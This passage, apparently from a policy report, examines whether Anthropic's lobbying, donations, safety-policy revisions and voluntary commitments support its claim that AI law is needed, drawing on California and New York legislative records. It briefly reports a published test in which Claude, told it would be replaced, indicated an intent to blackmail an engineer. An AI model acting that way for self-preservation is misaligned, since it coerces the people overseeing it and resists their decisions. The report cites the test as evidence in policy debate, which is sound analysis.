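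Researchers could recruit fewer officials if they asked them to rate the law before reading anything about companies, then adjusted for this baseline. If the earlier and later ratings had a correlation of 0.7, about half as many officials would be enough. But some officials might stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide part of the effect.

Officials in this experiment would read the disclaimer moments before answering, when it is most likely to work. To test how long the effect lasts, researchers could send the company's statement to another group a week before the survey. If the statement made little difference by then, Anthropic would need to repeat the warning whenever a committee took up a bill.

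## Whether Anthropic's other conduct supports its words

Lawmakers who doubt that Anthropic means its calls for regulation can look at what it did when a law had a chance of passing. Backing a law is evidence of sincerity if the law would bind Anthropic and the support exposes the company to harm that an insincere one would avoid. Support is little evidence if the law requires little more than Anthropic already does, or if the company waits until the fight is over. Anthropic undermines its warning that voluntary commitments are not enough if it weakens a law or invites people to rely on its own promises.

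Much of the evidence comes from Amodei. On December 7, 2026, he replied to a critic on X by recounting Anthropic's lobbying at length. The technology desk of the news site ifeng (凤凰网科技) published a full Chinese translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Amodei has an interest in defending Anthropic, and he says most of this work happened in private. But he admits some mistakes, and other people's accounts can be used to check parts of his story.

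### Amending SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. In July, Anthropic wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and offered to support the bill if he amended it. The company wanted him to drop a proposed state office for frontier models and to limit the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm occurred. Under Anthropic's proposal, courts would instead consider the quality of a developer's safety plan after a catastrophe. Wiener accepted much of what the company asked for. In August, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

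Anthropic's requests made the bill weaker. A state that mostly has to wait for a catastrophe before it can sue has a poor tool for preventing one. Amodei's defense is that the original bill could never have become law. He says Anthropic concluded that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that every large company detested the bill. (He doesn't count Anthropic, which had about 500 employees, as large at the time.)

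He therefore spent several weeks, for many hours a day, looking for a compromise. He read the bill repeatedly, asked other companies about their objections, drafted several alternative structures for the law and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic then tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition. Amodei thinks this nearly worked, but the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict.

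By his own account, then, the concessions didn't achieve their purpose, since the weakened bill still didn't become law. Newsom would presumably have vetoed a stricter bill too, so this doesn't show that Wiener should have kept the original. But Anthropic gave up some of the bill's strength based on a political forecast, and nobody can check whether a smaller concession would have done as well.

The letter of support is better evidence of sincerity. Amodei says one investor made extreme, mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. Staying neutral would have been easier, but Anthropic published the letter, and Amodei called the governor to repeat the company's position. The letter was hedged, so it helped the bill's supporters less than a plain endorsement would have.

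Amodei also thinks safety advocates helped create the coalition against regulation that shaped politics in 2025 and 2026, by pushing too strong a bill and making it a partisan cause on social media. That may be partly right, but he also says companies rejected the amended version, which suggests that much of the opposition did not depend on how strict the bill was.

### State laws in 2025 and 2026

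In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Amodei opposed it in a *New York Times* essay that also proposed a federal transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the freeze. Amodei says that several more attempts to override state law with federal law followed, and that Anthropic put substantial resources into fighting each of them.

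This work kept stronger laws possible, though a margin of 98 votes suggests that the Senate would have removed the freeze without Anthropic's help. Amodei thinks some government departments have been hostile to the company partly because it is willing to fight for regulation. Anthropic also quarreled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, so it is hard to say how much of the hostility came from its stance on regulation. Still, a company that only wanted to look responsible would have had little reason to publicly oppose a freeze that the White House favored.

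SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, required much less of the company. The California law requires large developers to report serious incidents and publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic had already been publishing one for two years. The final law also lacks the independent audits that an earlier version would have required. Amodei rejects the charge that Anthropic settled for a weakened bill. He says the company had earlier prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for SB 53, and that the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one other large company would be neutral. He doesn't describe what was in the stronger draft, so outsiders can't judge how much the bill's author gave up.

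Anthropic was less helpful on New York's RAISE Act, a similar law. After the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no official position and worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. In February 2026, Anthropic named the RAISE Act alongside SB 53 as the kind of transparency law that its RSP had helped inform. Amodei's history covers Anthropic's work in seven states, but not in New York. Anthropic therefore took some credit for the law, though it had not publicly backed the stricter version while the governor was considering it.

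Anthropic's record in 2026 is stronger. Amodei says the passage of SB 53 allowed the company to promote stricter bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also thinks it played a key part in Illinois passing the strongest state law in the country.

Outside reporting partly supports the Massachusetts claim. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a state Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic disagreed with other big technology companies over the proposal, and Amodei's account implies that Anthropic favored it. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's own policy requires independent review of its risk reports only under narrow conditions, as Williams and Freund point out. Anthropic's support for a stricter law is hard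 to explain if it wants its policy to be the most that the law requires.

### Political money

In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports political candidates who favor AI safeguards. Its main opponent is Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light national rules in place of state laws and had raised about $125 million from investors and technology executives. Amodei lists funding the opposition to Leading the Future among Anthropic's efforts in those years.

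Anthropic's $20 million donation to support candidates who favor AI safeguards is reasonable evidence that it wants some kind of AI law, because a company that didn't want regulation would get little it values in return except good publicity. The donation is weak evidence of how strict a law Anthropic wants, since a candidate can favor safeguards and still vote for a mild bill.

Lobbying totals are even less informative. Anthropic reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. US disclosure forms list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each or which changes it wanted, so readers can't tell from them whether a company tried to strengthen or weaken a safety bill.

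### The draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

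In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

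Blocking a model would also be difficult. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving it available.

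Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. But Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then make the rules stricter, so Anthropic would have drafted a ceiling on regulation. Hashim did like parts of the draft, and found its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

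Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the backlash put Anthropic on the defensive. The company soon promised changes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, published the fullest reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

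Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He said the company would revise the draft to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that did not limit regulation at the state or federal level. He defended the courts' role as a protection against abuse, and said the damage thresholds came from California law but probably needed to be reconsidered.

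Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, accepted that a government could abuse the power to block models. But he thought Cimino's comparison with workplace safety was wrong, because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to block a model first and argue in court afterward. That power matters more if the only people who have looked inside the company are evaluators it chose.

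Amodei answers that judicial review can make regulators stricter. In his view, an agency with unlimited power to block models doesn't have to follow a disciplined process, and may approve more models than an agency that has to justify its decisions in court. This is a sensible reason to involve a court, but it doesn't explain why the court should weigh only the harms of blocking.

He accepts responsibility for two mistakes, packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill and making its language on preemption too broad. He says he never read the draft because the company wasn't making a serious effort to pass it. Some congressional offices had asked to see the June 2026 proposal in legislative form, and he regarded the result as an early step in a long process. But in October an Anthropic spokesperson had described the same text as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act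 on", which makes it sound like more than a rough exercise.

Amodei also insists that Anthropic has always advocated the policies it published. But on evaluators, at least, the draft was much weaker than the June proposal, because it let evaluators certify themselves, while the June proposal would have the government authorize and inspect any private testers.

| What Anthropic did | Effect on the law | Price it paid | How it bears on the disclaimer |
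|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for amendments to SB 1047 | Weakened the bill | Weeks of Amodei's time | Cuts against it, unless the original bill was doomed |
| Supported the amended SB 1047 | None, because of the veto | Conflict with rivals and an investor | Costly support |
| Opposed the freeze on state laws | Helped keep states free to legislate | Probably some government hostility | Costly support |
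| Endorsed SB 53 | Helped a modest law pass | Little, since it already published a framework | Mostly costless support |
| Took no position on the RAISE Act, then cited it | None visible | None | Costless support |
| Backed stricter state bills in 2026 | Would go beyond SB 53 | Outside checks on its own models | Costly support |
| Gave $20 million to Public First Action | Helped candidates who favor safeguards | $20 million | Costly support for some law |
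| Circulated the draft federal bill | Would override state laws and make blocking hard | Its reputation, once the text leaked | Cuts against it |

Both acts that undermined the disclaimer involved Anthropic writing legal text. The company looks better when it backs other people's bills or opposes attempts to block them. This fits the earlier conclusion that lawmakers can believe a company's broad claim that law is necessary and still get the details from other sources. The stronger draft that preceded SB 53 may be an exception, if Amodei's description of it is accurate.

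### What the February 2026 revision changed

Twelve days after announcing its donation, Anthropic published the third major version of its RSP. The company dropped the implied pause and separated its own plans, which don't depend on what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them, but now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

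Anthropic turned some of its own commitments into recommendations for the industry. One was to protect the weights of more dangerous models to a high standard against theft by states. Anthropic kept all the safeguards already in place, including its ASL-3 protections.

The company also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it will grade itself on. One goal is to develop a way of testing its systems that finds weaknesses better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program. Another is to publish a "regulatory ladder" of policies that get stricter as risks increase. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments. It does commit to publishing a risk report every three to six months, in which it must discuss any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.

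The first of Anthropic's three reasons for the revision was that the evidence was ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer easily argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but this uncertainty left it with a weak case.

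The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that no company could supply the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

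Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the revision, adds another reason. Because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to pause, employees were under pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic's judgments were unreasonable, but he felt the pressure. A legislator could take this as an argument for outside evaluators, since a company has the same incentive whenever it decides whether its own model is dangerous.

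### Two readings of the revision

On one reading, the revision proves that the disclaimer was true. In 2024 Amodei said nothing ensured that companies followed their guidelines. Fifteen months later, Anthropic, the company best known for its safety policy, dropped that policy's most famous implication, partly because its competitors would not stop. That would make the revision strong evidence for lawmakers that voluntary commitments need a law behind them.

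On the other reading, the revision makes Anthropic less credible when it asks for a law. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, understood the old pledge to mean that Anthropic would stop building its models if it could not control them. Her colleague Heidy Khlaaf argues, in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thinks its policies had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

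Some critics had complained about looser commitments well before the February 2026 revision. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the October 2024 revision because it thought vaguer descriptions had replaced precise thresholds. This pattern matters to lawmakers because it suggests that the February revision was not a single exception forced by unusual circumstances.

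Karnofsky foresaw that regulators might dismiss a company's recommendation of safeguards it won't adopt as empty talk, or might conclude that even Anthropic can't keep risks low without regulation. He thinks the facts behind both reactions are mostly true: companies won't take the most demanding steps alone, and governments can't leave the matter to them. He never expected these policies to produce a long voluntary pause.

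The readings are compatible. If a critic is right that Anthropic dropped the implied pause purely for profit, a lawmaker has less reason to take the company's advice about what a law should contain. But she still has at least as much reason as before to doubt voluntary commitments and want a law instead, because this commitment lasted less than two and a half years.

Neither reading accounts for how weaker promises could affect legislation. In 2023, Karnofsky hoped that governments with enough political will would treat voluntary practice as a floor. He now thinks governments find it much easier to require what companies already do than to require something new. If so, companies that promise less also lower the standard that a cautious legislature is likely to adopt. A bill modeled on Anthropic's firm commitments in 2025 could have included strong protection against theft by states, but one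 modeled on its 2026 commitments would leave that out unless the drafters also used the company's recommendations for the industry.

Other developers might also follow Anthropic in loosening their commitments. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, described a vicious cycle in *AI Safety Newsletter #69* in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which then encourages companies to loosen them further. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was describing a broader retreat. Anthropic didn't necessarily start it, since its competitors faced the same commercial pressure.

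Williams and Freund viewed the revision negatively at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they blamed the company for failing to correct the impression that its pause commitment was binding. They also argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic says, the company should push harder for regulation than it seemed to be doing in early 2026.

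Anthropic partly answered this criticism in June, when it proposed binding tests, but its October draft gave critics new grounds for it. The company has also continued to use the RSP to reassure people. In September a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and pointed to its model testing and the RSP. Seven months earlier, it had explained why that policy could not keep risks low unless others acted too. Citing the policy as a defense without that explanation encourages people to infer that voluntary commitments are enough, which the disclaimer is supposed to prevent.

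### How well companies kept their White House commitments

The RSP is only one set of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* examines whether companies kept the eight commitments, which Apple became the 16th company to sign in 2024. It divides them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. Two of the four researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and discussed the rest with their colleagues to settle them.

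| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

Anthropic met 24 of the 30 indicators and was the only company to disclose an insider risk program. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. But Anthropic also received full marks for watermarking audio and images, probably because Claude produced neither.

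Companies averaged only 17 percent on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. The researchers counted only public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure, so a zero does not prove that a company had poor security. Companies also have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But lawmakers who want to know whether companies kept their word lack the same evidence. The researchers warned that a public commitment "can give the illusion that the company is taking significant action".

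The signatories' average score of 53 percent supports Anthropic's argument better than its own 80 percent does. Anthropic's high score makes the company look trustworthy, which makes its example more reassuring. The average shows that most signatories could not, or did not, demonstrate that they had kept their promises. If Anthropic cited the whole table when it called for legislation, it would give lawmakers evidence about the industry instead of another assurance about itself.

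### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on the company's reputation. The signatories say Anthropic warns about AI systems that improve themselves while racing to build them first. They accuse it of using its safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public, even though the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

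The Center for AI Safety called the statement's signatories a rare coalition in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) that they included safety researchers, advocates of open-source AI and accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. The signatories included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. People with such different views are unlikely to agree on what a law should require, and the statement does not call for one.

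The charge that Anthropic quietly weakened its safety pledges is partly fair. Anthropic did weaken them, but it announced the change in a public post and explained its reasons. The charge about lobbying fits the October draft and, less clearly, the amendments to SB 1047, but not the company's opposition to the freeze on state laws or its support for frequent outside evaluations in Massachusetts.

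The statement could serve part of the disclaimer's purpose. Its signatories tell lawmakers not to be reassured by Anthropic, and most of them have no obvious financial interest in the company being regulated. But they also give lawmakers a reason to ignore Anthropic when it asks for regulation. Lawmakers would move closer to Anthropic's stated position if they concluded that every AI company needs supervision, but they may do nothing if they conclude only that Anthropic is hypocritical.

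Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. Amodei doesn't mention it in his December post, but he disputes a similar charge about lobbying. He asks critics not to assume that every disagreement reflects the company's commercial interests, arguing that its experience training and releasing models helps it predict how a bill would work in practice. He concedes that Anthropic is not free of bias.

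Amodei also makes promises that outsiders can check. He says Anthropic will support internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, and evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to an employee's. It will also support waiting periods to slow the process of AI systems building better ones, and rules that hold back development when safety requires it. He wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic has to do little to keep these promises until a bill contains them. A mandatory waiting period would slow its own research at a time when it has new shareholders to satisfy. If the company backs a bill that contains such a provision and is close to passing, without seeking amendments that would make the provision ineffective, lawmakers will have better evidence of its sincerity than any of its statements so far.

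## How state lawmakers read voluntary conduct

California's legislature passed two bills on frontier AI, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Officials who opposed SB 1047 gave reasons other than companies' voluntary commitments, while the bill's supporters in the legislature cited those commitments as an argument for making them compulsory. This suggests that lawmakers did not see the commitments as a substitute for law. The possibility that they treated the commitments as a ceiling on what the law should require is harder to dismiss, because SB 53 ended up close to what leading companies were already doing.

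### Company commitments as an argument for SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, his office credited developers with "important first steps" but warned that the state "cannot afford to be complacent". The bill would require precautions "in line with industry-leading best practices".

When the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill in April, it listed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) promises that Anthropic and six other companies had made at the White House in 2023, including outside testing before release and protection of model weights. It pointed out that "the very companies that would be regulated by this bill" had promised similar safeguards. That made it harder to accept the complaint by Chamber of Progress, a trade group, that the bill's certification rules were "hopelessly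 unworkable". This floor reading fits Denicolò's model, in which a leading firm's good conduct persuades the government that compliance is affordable.

The committee also suggested that Wiener go beyond current practice by authorizing or mandating audits by the government or accredited third parties. It quoted the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which said that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework".

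One provision in this version would have required developers to follow industry best practices, including the safety tests used at companies with comparable models. If Anthropic had adopted a better test, its competitors might have had to adopt it too, so good conduct could have kept raising the legal standard. Trade groups objected that nobody could tell what would count as a best practice, and the committee agreed that the wording was arguably too vague.

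The committee argued for testing by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the US Senate in May 2023 that it was "vital" for AI companies to meet safety requirements. Amodei's testimony two months later would have supported the committee's case better, because he also warned that care by responsible companies would not be enough. The committee did mention Amodei as a signatory of a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, but its case for the safeguards left out his warning about relying on companies.

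In June, a second committee made a similar argument but was more suspicious of the companies. In its own *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". The word "claim" reflects that suspicion, and the committee proposed amendments requiring developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. It also clarified that the bill banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

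The committee opened its analysis by quoting an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that the companies' own governance structures would not change this. The quotation is the closest thing to a disclaimer in these documents. It came from employees who were criticizing the industry, which makes it more credible than a warning from a chief executive who might profit from regulation.

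Both committees favored regulation, so they had good reason to cite company commitments in the way that most helped their case. But the commitments clearly gave supporters an argument for the bill and didn't stop the Senate from passing it 32 to 1.

### The case against SB 1047

Those who cited voluntary commitments against the bill were mostly lobbyists. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged Assembly members to vote no and support a national approach, and said that many of the Chamber's members had accepted the White House commitments for that reason. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) also opposed the bill and said it supported "voluntary measures proposed by the White House".

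Two other trade associations, SIIA and CTA, pointed to cooperation with government. Their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) says that leading companies were "working closely with the AI Safety Institute", a federal body, and calls this "a sensible way to advance frontier model safety". Companies took part voluntarily, so the associations' argument is close to the substitute reading.

The California Chamber of Commerce changed its argument slightly when it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024. Its *Request for Veto* (2024) again mentioned the White House commitments, but said the Chamber would support "doing something similar in California" through an executive order or a bill the following year. This fits the ceiling reading, under which a law should resemble the voluntary commitments. The offer did not bind the Chamber to anything, however, and when SB 53 arrived a year later,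 the Chamber opposed it unless the legislature amended it further.

These groups cited commitments that many companies had made together, not Anthropic's RSP. That is what one would expect from the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which officials cared much more about how many companies took part than about how much each one did. If a lobbyist cited only the RSP, lawmakers would likely ask what other companies were doing.

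NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups asked for a veto without mentioning voluntary commitments. They called the harms "entirely theoretical" and wanted laws against misuse of AI instead of rules for developers. Someone who doubts that a danger exists won't care how well companies manage it, so neither better conduct by Anthropic nor a disclaimer would have changed this argument.

Members of Congress from California also gave different reasons. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected in an August 7 letter to Wiener, posted by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), that the bill would make companies follow guidance from industry and federal scientists that "does not yet exist". On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats wrote to Newsom that methods for understanding and reducing the risks were "still in their infancy" (Roll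 Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). They also feared "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit".

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) repeated the point four days later in a letter to the Assembly's speaker, calling AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". Neither this letter nor the August 7 letter mentions companies' safety commitments. Lofgren thought nobody yet had tests good enough to write into law. Her objection is almost the reverse of the substitute reading, in which a lawmaker finds Anthropic's testing reassuring because she thinks the tests work.

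In the first version of its RSP, Anthropic warned that its tests for dangerous capabilities would not be comprehensive. A lawmaker could conclude from this that companies need supervision, but Lofgren could have quoted the same passage to support her argument that the science was too immature for a mandate. An admission that the tests are poor only supports regulation if the company also explains what a law could usefully require in the meantime.

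These members wanted federal action instead of California's bill. After the veto, Lofgren said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the issue should be "handled at the federal level" and that Congress and the administration were both moving on it. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quoted a reminder to the members that they had offered work in Congress and federal agencies "as an alternative" to the bill. In August 2026, nearly two years later, Congress was still only considering bills on the subject.

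Newsom's reasons were similar. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reprints much of his veto message, in which he objected that the vetoed bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted a law based on evidence about where AI was heading, and mentioned work by the federal AI Safety Institute and his own agencies. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

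Governor Newsom did not cite companies' commitments as a reason for the veto. The closest he came was in an announcement that day, which mentioned that the state's emergency office was working with frontier model companies to analyze risks to energy infrastructure (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024). That cooperation addressed a narrow problem, and nobody presented it as a replacement for the bill.

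Newsom also raised something like the legitimization worry about the bill itself. He wrote that by regulating only the most expensive models, SB 1047 "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The logic is sound, since a partial law can reassure people as easily as a partial voluntary policy. But the objection can't have been decisive, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to models above a threshold of computing power and places weaker requirements on them.

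Companies' voluntary conduct may still have reassured officials privately. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor who wants to keep them may find it easier to veto a bill if the companies seem responsible. But the public record contains much better evidence for other motives, namely concern about the economy, doubts about the science and deference to Congress.

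Senator Scott Wiener explicitly rejected the idea that voluntary commitments can substitute for regulation. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he called the large labs' commitments "admirable" but said that such commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He cited no company's warning to that effect, and Amodei's bluntest statement of the point came two months later.

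### From voluntary practice to legal duty in SB 53

The legislature put its reasoning about voluntary conduct into SB 53 itself. Finding (l), as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, has three steps:

1. Major developers have already voluntarily made publishing a frontier AI framework "an industry best practice".
2. But "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.
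3. Therefore, "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required".

The first step shows that the duty is feasible, and the second explains why voluntary action isn't enough. With both, the legislature clearly rejected the view that voluntary action can substitute for a mandate. It justified the mandate by pointing to the developers who fell short.

The second step also limits what the law can achieve. The legislature criticized the consistency and quality of companies' reporting. It did not find that their safeguards were too weak, or that they might release a dangerous model despite reporting on it properly. Because it described the problem as a lack of information, it could solve it by requiring information. It acknowledged in finding (p) that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", so the law still leaves part of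 the public's protection to voluntary conduct.

In a press release on SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's office named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies with voluntary commitments and said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

In its September 2025 analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic among the supporters and printed its letter, in which the company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" it already followed. Anthropic also warned in the letter that without the law, labs "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The committee did not rely on this warning in its own reasoning.

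The committee made more use of a test result that Anthropic had published in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. Researchers had told Claude that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model indicated an intent to blackmail him. The committee cited this as evidence that humans might lose control of AI systems. Voluntary disclosure can therefore increase demand for law whether or not lawmakers believe the company's political statements or trust its motives, because the test results themselves can alarm them.

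The committee also worried about voluntary disclosures, which it said differed so much between developers that they could "create the false impression that some foundation models are inherently safer". Anthropic's detailed system cards could presumably mislead readers by making its models look safer because the company had tested them, or more dangerous because it had published what it found. A common reporting standard would help with both problems.

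The table applies the three questions for official documents to the main texts on both bills.

| Document | Cites voluntary conduct | Cites a disclaimer | Conclusion about law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Senate Judiciary Committee on SB 1047 | Yes | No | Require similar safeguards and consider audits |
| California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on SB 1047 | Yes | Only from employees | Require safeguards and audits |
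| Lofgren and Eshoo on SB 1047 | No | No | Leave the matter to the federal government |
| Newsom's veto message | No | No | Pass a different law |
| Wiener's reply to the veto | Yes | No | Pass binding rules |
| Finding (l) of SB 53 | Yes | No | Require consistent reporting |
| California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on SB 53 | Yes | Only in Anthropic's printed letter | Require disclosure |

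None of these documents uses both a company's conduct and its disclaimer to argue for going beyond current practice, which would have been the best evidence for Anthropic's reply. Like Anthropic, legislators concluded that voluntary commitments are not enough, but they appear to have done so independently.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, when its members could see much the same company practices as California's lawmakers. That September, before Governor Kathy Hochul had decided whether to sign the bill, the California committee compared it with SB 53. Both bills required a safety framework and incident reports, but the RAISE Act gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 generally gave them 15 days. The RAISE Act also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for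 later ones, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

Company practice did not prevent New York's legislators from asking for more than California did. The bill became milder only in negotiations with Hochul, who by then could use SB 53 as a model, so company practice may have influenced New York's law through California's.

The sponsors of the RAISE Act, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, joined Senator Scott Wiener and legislators from Illinois in signing the 2026 letter that asked frontier labs for an independently verified pacing framework, in addition to government action. According to Wiener's office, they wanted companies to act at once instead of racing ahead "while governments work to catch up". These lawmakers treat voluntary commitments as a stopgap. Wiener was also asking companies to accept voluntarily the kind of outside checking that he had been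 unable to keep in SB 53.

### Whether company practice became a ceiling

SB 53 asks much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, and it stays much closer to what companies already did.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Leading companies' practice before SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training, with safeguards against critical harm | Developer writes, publishes and follows its own framework | Many published frameworks |
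| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Companies decided for themselves |
| Outside checks | Mandatory third-party audits | Developer describes how it uses third parties | Some outside testing, by choice |
| State oversight | A board with power to update the rules' scope | A state department recommends updates to the legislature | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation | None |

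SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat, for a model that took $100 million of computing power to train. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, since the law defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

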